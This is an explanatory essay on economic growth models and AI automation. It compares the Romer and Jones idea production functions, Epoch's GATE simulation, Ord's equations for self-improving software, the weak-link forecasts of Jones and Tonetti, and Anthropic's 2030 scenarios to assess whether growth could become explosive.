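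In *Second-wave endogenous growth models and automation*, Trammell identifies two possible solutions. One is to follow Young and assume that extra research on any single product soon achieves very little. Research speed then again has a maximum, and full automation produces at most double-exponential growth. Trammell finds such a limit believable, but the 2026 paper calls returns that diminish this severely "empirically questionable" and notes that assuming them almost rules out scale effects from the start.

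The other possibility is that the economy really has been this inefficient. In that case, AI researchers could produce extremely fast growth by coordinating to concentrate on a few products, even if they were no smarter or more numerous than human researchers were generations ago. Trammell thinks this is much less plausible, and he is probably right.

In a model by Aghion, Bergeaud and colleagues (2026), new products replace exhausted ones, as in the reply to Bloom and colleagues. AI that only helped existing firms would presumably make them run out of ideas sooner, and growth would still depend on how quickly new firms made discoveries.

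### The knife-edge charge

The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023) criticises Davidson and a later paper by Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu for relying on a result that holds only at an exact parameter value (a knife-edge). In the simplest model, output depends only on capital raised to some power. Growth fades if the power is slightly below 1, and output reaches infinity if it is slightly above.

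The charge is correct for steady exponential growth, which needs a power of exactly 1. Explosive growth only needs to be on the right side of the line. The condition for automated research can be written as

α + λ/β > 1

With returns to research of 1/3, any α above 2/3 satisfies the condition for hyperbolic growth. Erdil and Besiroglu found such growth with α as low as 0.68, according to the essay. A small error in α or the returns to research matters only near the boundary, where growth would speed up or slow down very gradually anyway.

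A better objection in the same essay is that returns to research (λ) might fall towards zero if AI added enormous numbers of researchers. Nobody has observed research effort growing that fast, so the estimates can't rule this out. But even if λ did fall to zero, research would reach a maximum speed, and full automation would still give double-exponential growth as long as technology kept improving at that speed.

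If even one essential task still needs people, that weak link can eventually hold back everything else, however much machines can do. Almost complete automation can therefore have a very different long-run result from complete automation. Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti have built forecasts around this problem.

The table assumes that machines can do every task in research, or in both research and production, and that no natural resource sets a hard limit.

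| Model | Only research automated | Research and production automated |
|---|---|---|
| Romer (β = 0) | Hyperbolic growth | Hyperbolic growth |
| Jones, λ/β = 1/3 | Fast transition, then growth at 1/2 of population growth instead of 1/3 | Hyperbolic growth |
| Jones, λ/β above 1 | Hyperbolic growth | Hyperbolic growth |
| Second-generation, with a maximum research speed | Growth rises to the maximum at most | Double-exponential growth |
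| Second-generation, with profits limiting research | Growth may rise, stay the same or fall | Double-exponential growth if technology keeps improving at a constant rate |
| Second-generation, with AI concentrating research on few products | Extremely fast growth | Extremely fast growth |

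## Forecasts built on these models, 2023 to 2026

Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies AI trends, has published some of the best-known work on explosive growth. In *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about even. One of their arguments uses the condition for hyperbolic growth given earlier, α + λ/β > 1.

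Erdil and Besiroglu also argue that rapid growth wouldn't require new ideas if people invested part of their output in machines and AI workers. They estimate that the hardware for one AI worker would cost about $15,000 if its software were as efficient as the human brain. At that price, saving 20% of output would be enough for growth of more than 30% a year, even with no change in technology. The argument assumes that AI can do an average American worker's job, but it doesn't depend on β, so it is compatible with both Romer's and Jones's idea production functions.

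Erdil and Besiroglu reviewed nine objections and found none decisive. They still warned against high confidence, partly because regulation or scarce inputs such as land and energy could hold growth back.

### Epoch's simulation

Epoch's *GATE* (2025) simulates an economy in which investment pays for chips and for research on better hardware and software. More computing power lets AI do a larger share of work tasks, and the extra output pays for more investment. Research follows Jones's model, so improvements in chips and software get harder to find. But the simulation leaves out all productivity growth unrelated to AI, so the poor returns to research in the wider economy don't affect its results.

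In *AI and explosive growth redux*, Potlogea and Ho (2025) report that growth can exceed 20% a year once AI has automated 30% of tasks, and that growth above 30% requires automating roughly 50% to 70% of tasks.

This happens even though tasks in GATE are weak links. The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one task can replace another. At zero, production needs tasks in fixed proportions. At any value below 1, even an infinite amount of one task can't make up for a shortage of another. GATE's default is about 0.6.

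Potlogea and Ho then added three obstacles: AI developers captured only part of the value of their research, investors were unsure how much AI could automate, and displaced workers couldn't move to other tasks. Growth in the model was still 12% a year with 40% of tasks automated, and it was explosive near full automation.

The default simulation also has the world economy growing by 23% in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho themselves consider extremely unlikely. Investment is a large part of the problem. GATE calculates how much a planner would invest to maximise the value of consumption, and for AI in 2025 this comes to $25 trillion, about a quarter of world output. Actual investment is far smaller, and Potlogea and Ho aren't sure why the gap is so wide. They conclude that neither confident scepticism nor near-certainty about explosive growth is justified. That seems right, though GATE is better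 evidence about how fast the economy could grow than about how fast it will.

### Software that improves itself

AI systems can also do research on their own software, using chips that already exist. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, sets out the mathematics behind several recent models of this. Let A be the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much work it does with a given amount of computing power, C. If AI does all the research, the effective number of researchers is C × A. Putting this in place of L in the idea production function gives

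growth rate of A = δ × (C × A)^λ × A^(−β) = δ × C^λ × A^(λ−β)

Better software adds researchers, so growth accelerates on fixed hardware if λ/β is above 1, the same threshold as before. Here λ and β describe software research, where returns seem to be much higher than in the economy as a whole. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson argued in 2025 that λ/β for software is probably above 1.

Near the threshold, growth accelerates slowly. With λ at 1 and β at 0.8, each doubling of software efficiency raises the growth rate of efficiency by 15%. After ten doublings, software is about 1,000 times as efficient and the growth rate has quadrupled. With β at 1.25, the growth rate would instead have fallen to less than a fifth of its starting value.

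AI researchers also need computing power for experiments, and adding researchers doesn't add chips. Suppose research effort depends equally on the number of researchers and on this computing power, as the square root of their product. Only half of each gain in efficiency then feeds back into research, and λ/β has to exceed 2. If limited computing power for experiments caps research effort however many researchers there are, no ratio is high enough, and software progress eventually slows as it would with a fixed number of researchers. But more efficient software might reduce the computing power each experiment needs, which would restore some of the feedback.

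Past data can't easily settle this, because the number of AI researchers and their computing power grew at the same time. A speaker on the podcast Epoch After Hours defends Jones's equation as a reasonable simplification for many purposes, but thinks it could mislead in either direction.

Ord raises the separate problem that each generation of AI takes time to build before it can help with the next. Unless that time falls rapidly towards zero, efficiency can't reach infinity in finite time, however much each generation improves on the last. Growth could still be faster than exponential. Ord also notes that the equation counts only gains in efficiency, so AI that became more intelligent as well might progress faster.

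### How much automation is enough?

Better chips also add AI researchers, and a richer economy can buy more chips. Davidson, Basil Halperin, Thomas Houlden and Anton Korinek combined these feedback loops in a 2026 paper. In models of this kind, growth explodes when a 1% advance in technology leads, through all the loops combined, to a further advance of more than 1%. Automating a task strengthens the feedback because the supply of that task then grows with the economy instead of with the population.

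They use published estimates of the returns to research, including those of Bloom and colleagues, to calculate how much automation would produce explosive growth. *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a World Commerce Review column about their work, puts the threshold at 13% of tasks if every sector automates equally. Automating 8% would double long-run growth. Long-run growth is roughly proportional to 1/(1 − feedback), so it doubles about halfway to the threshold and then rises steeply. Automating a task in hardware research has several times the effect of automating one in final goods production, because returns to research on chips have been so high.

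The 13% threshold can't be right if the other 87% of tasks are weak links, so it holds only if tasks are fairly easy to substitute for one another. It is also a long-run condition, and an economy just past it could take a long time to show the effect.

### Growth with weak links

*Past Automation and Future A.I.*, by Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti (March 2026 draft), makes the opposite assumption about tasks and sets the elasticity of substitution between them at 0.3. At that elasticity, US output would rise by less than 1% if AI did all software tasks infinitely well, because software is only about 2% of GDP. If AI did cognitive work worth a third of GDP infinitely well, output would rise by 18%. The same formula gives a 50% rise with an elasticity of 0.5, and about 85% with GATE's 0.6.

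Those examples hold the set of automated tasks fixed. In the full model, new ideas improve machines faster than people, so machines become the cheaper way to do more and more tasks. The extra output pays for more research, which leads to more automation. Jones and Tonetti measure the strength of this loop with a single number, Φ (the capital letter phi, unrelated to the φ in some versions of the idea production function):

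Φ = (λ/β) × (θ_people + θ_machines × s/(1 − s))

Each θ is the percentage by which a 1% rise in the stock of ideas makes people or machines more productive at a task, and s is capital's share of income, about 36% in the long run.

Growth is semi-endogenous if Φ is below 1, fully endogenous if it is exactly 1, and explosive if it is above 1. This assumes that the share of tasks done by people shrinks towards zero without reaching it.

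Jones and Tonetti try two sets of numbers. In one, machines keep improving as they have in US private business since 1950. In the other, machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry.

| | Private business | Computer industry |
|---|---|---|
| How much faster machines improve than people, in percentage points a year | 3.6 | 9.5 |
| Φ | 0.95 | 2.06 |
| Growth in income per person | 2.5% a year by 2075 | Almost 10% a year by 2040 |
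| Long-run result | 19% a year if the population grows by 1% | Infinite income around 2060 |

Both columns use a λ of 1 and a β of 3, so the same idea production function gives semi-endogenous growth in one column and explosive growth in the other.

Jones and Tonetti also give an approximation that connects Φ to historical data:

Φ ≈ (productivity growth of people + 1.43 × rate of automation) / growth of output

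The 1.43 comes from the elasticity of 0.3 and does not depend on the returns to research. If ideas were easier to find than economists think, there would have been more of them, and each must have contributed less to the growth that occurred. These two changes roughly cancel, so β matters less in this forecast than how quickly machines take over tasks.

The rate of automation is also the least reliable number. Jones and Tonetti got it by asking ChatGPT to list the tasks in each industry and estimate how far machines had taken over each one in different years. They call this measurement "heroic." If the true rate were half as high, their minimum estimate of machines' lead over people in private business would fall from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1.

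Weak links slow growth in both cases. The private-business economy is heading for 19% growth, but tasks that still need people hold it back so much that incomes in 2060 are only 13% higher than if growth had stayed at 2%. In the computer case, a simple equation with the same Φ and initial growth would reach infinity in 23 years, while the full model, where weak links disappear gradually, takes about 40.

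If some tasks always need people, neither economy explodes. If machines could never do 5% of tasks, infinite productivity in the other 95% would make the economy about 3.6 times as large, but growth would then fall to the rate at which people improve, which Jones and Tonetti assume is 0.5% a year. If machines can eventually do everything, even the private-business economy explodes, though Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), a summary of a talk by the two economists, puts that about two centuries away. These futures look the same for the first 75 years, so no one could tell from growth statistics which one was coming.

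The forecast figures have changed since March. In his slides for a May talk, *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), Jones renames the computer case "Moore's Law Everywhere" and raises its growth rate to 13% by 2040, but barely changes the private-business case. Jones and Tonetti's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026) came out as a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper on 23 November.

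A day later, Neely (2026), in *Automation gains are bounded. Automation failures are not*, described another result from Jones and Tonetti. Making tasks worth 1% of GDP ten times as productive adds less than 1% to output, but making them ten times less productive initially cuts output by 68%. An elasticity of 0.3 would give a fall of about 39%, while a fall of 68% requires an elasticity of about 0.2. Jones and Tonetti may therefore have lowered the elasticity since March, which would make weak links limit output even more.

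### Is the model too old-fashioned?

Dominic Coey's *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) is a reply to an earlier draft. Coey accepts the model as a way to measure past automation but doubts that it will change the minds of AI optimists, because little in it is specific to AI.

One of his complaints is that the model has a single stock of ideas, which improves machines at every task in a fixed pattern, whereas companies would have strong reasons to aim their research at whichever task was limiting progress on the rest. A single stock also can't represent AI that improves itself, as in Ord's equation. And AI could change the idea production function, for example by helping scientists find and combine earlier work (a lower β) or choose better experiments (a higher λ).

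Coey also suggests adding digital workers that people can accumulate by investing. This would change less than it seems to, because machines in the model can already replace people completely at a task once they are good enough. How soon they become good enough at the last few tasks matters more. Coey's best suggestion is research aimed at bottlenecks, because it would bring that date forward. But he admits he hasn't built a model with these changes, so it isn't clear how much they would speed up growth.

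In *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), the blogger Bayesian Investor disagrees mainly about timing, expecting automation to come earlier than even the "Moore's Law Everywhere" case allows and growth to reach at least 30% by 2040 as a result. The computer industry's past may indeed be a poor guide to how fast AI can progress, but assuming the same pace for tasks such as nursing and construction is already extreme.

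### The next fifteen years

The economists Ben Moll and Alex Imas expect AI capabilities to keep increasing very rapidly but think growth above 10% a year is extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (2026), they suggest 4–5% a year as a more reasonable baseline. They recommend thinking first about how rich people would become. Over 15 years, growth of 4.7% a year would make people twice as rich, and 16.6% would make them ten times as rich. They have also bet that growth in US GDP per person will stay below 15% in every year through 2033.

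In their view, double-digit growth needs five things to happen together:

- AI automates work quickly across the whole economy.
- People keep spending heavily on what AI produces, not on goods and services that still need human workers or scarce materials.
- There are enough buyers for the extra output, and firms invest to produce it.
- AI-driven cyberattacks don't destroy too much value.
- AI automates research, and technology improves explosively.

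Only the last of these concerns the idea production function. Moll and Imas could accept Romer's model and still reject double-digit growth because of the other four. The last may not even be necessary for a growth explosion, since they show that automation can cause one in a version of Solow's model, which doesn't explain technology through research. Their forecast is mostly a judgement about how slowly companies and consumers change.

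The Anthropic Institute, part of the AI company Anthropic, published a more detailed model the same month. Jones and Korinek are two of its five authors. Jones has been an Anthropic employee since 30 June 2026, on leave from Stanford, according to the author's note in *AI与我们的经济未来* (2026), a Chinese translation of one of his articles. He finished the original article before the company approached him.

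*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) describes three possible paths to 2030 and attaches no probabilities to them. US GDP in 2030 is 1.6% higher than it would be without AI in the modest scenario, 8.3% higher in the substantial one and 32% higher in the extreme one, in which GDP is growing by 15% a year by then.

These results come almost entirely from assumptions about how many tasks AI can do, how widely people use it and how much it helps. In the substantial scenario, AI can help with 30% of people's work, people use it for 40% of that work, and it cuts costs by about 36% where they use it. Because labour earns 60% of income, these savings raise total factor productivity by about 3%. The rest of the increase in GDP comes mainly from additional capital.

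Research follows Jones's model, with returns of 0.35, and adds very little. In the extreme scenario, research spending is 32% higher in 2030 because it rises with GDP. That much extra research would eventually raise the level of technology by 10%, but the gain by 2030 is only 0.6%. Romer's model would give nearly the same result, because ideas have little time to become harder to find. With either value of β, technology would be improving by about 2.2% a year in 2030, compared with 1.67% without AI.

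The model also assumes that new ideas don't make AI better at automating work. Korinek and colleagues instead include any AI self-improvement in the productivity gains they choose for each scenario. This matters most in the extreme scenario, which would probably require self-improving AI, according to Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, the web page that presents the model. More than one outside reviewer argued that the model may underestimate how much AI could speed up technological progress.

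By 2030 in that scenario, machines have taken over 27% of the work that people did in 2024, measured by pay. That is about twice the 13% at which growth becomes explosive in the model Korinek built with Davidson, Halperin and Houlden. The Anthropic model can't produce explosive growth at any level of automation, because it leaves out the feedback from research to automation and treats tasks as weak links.
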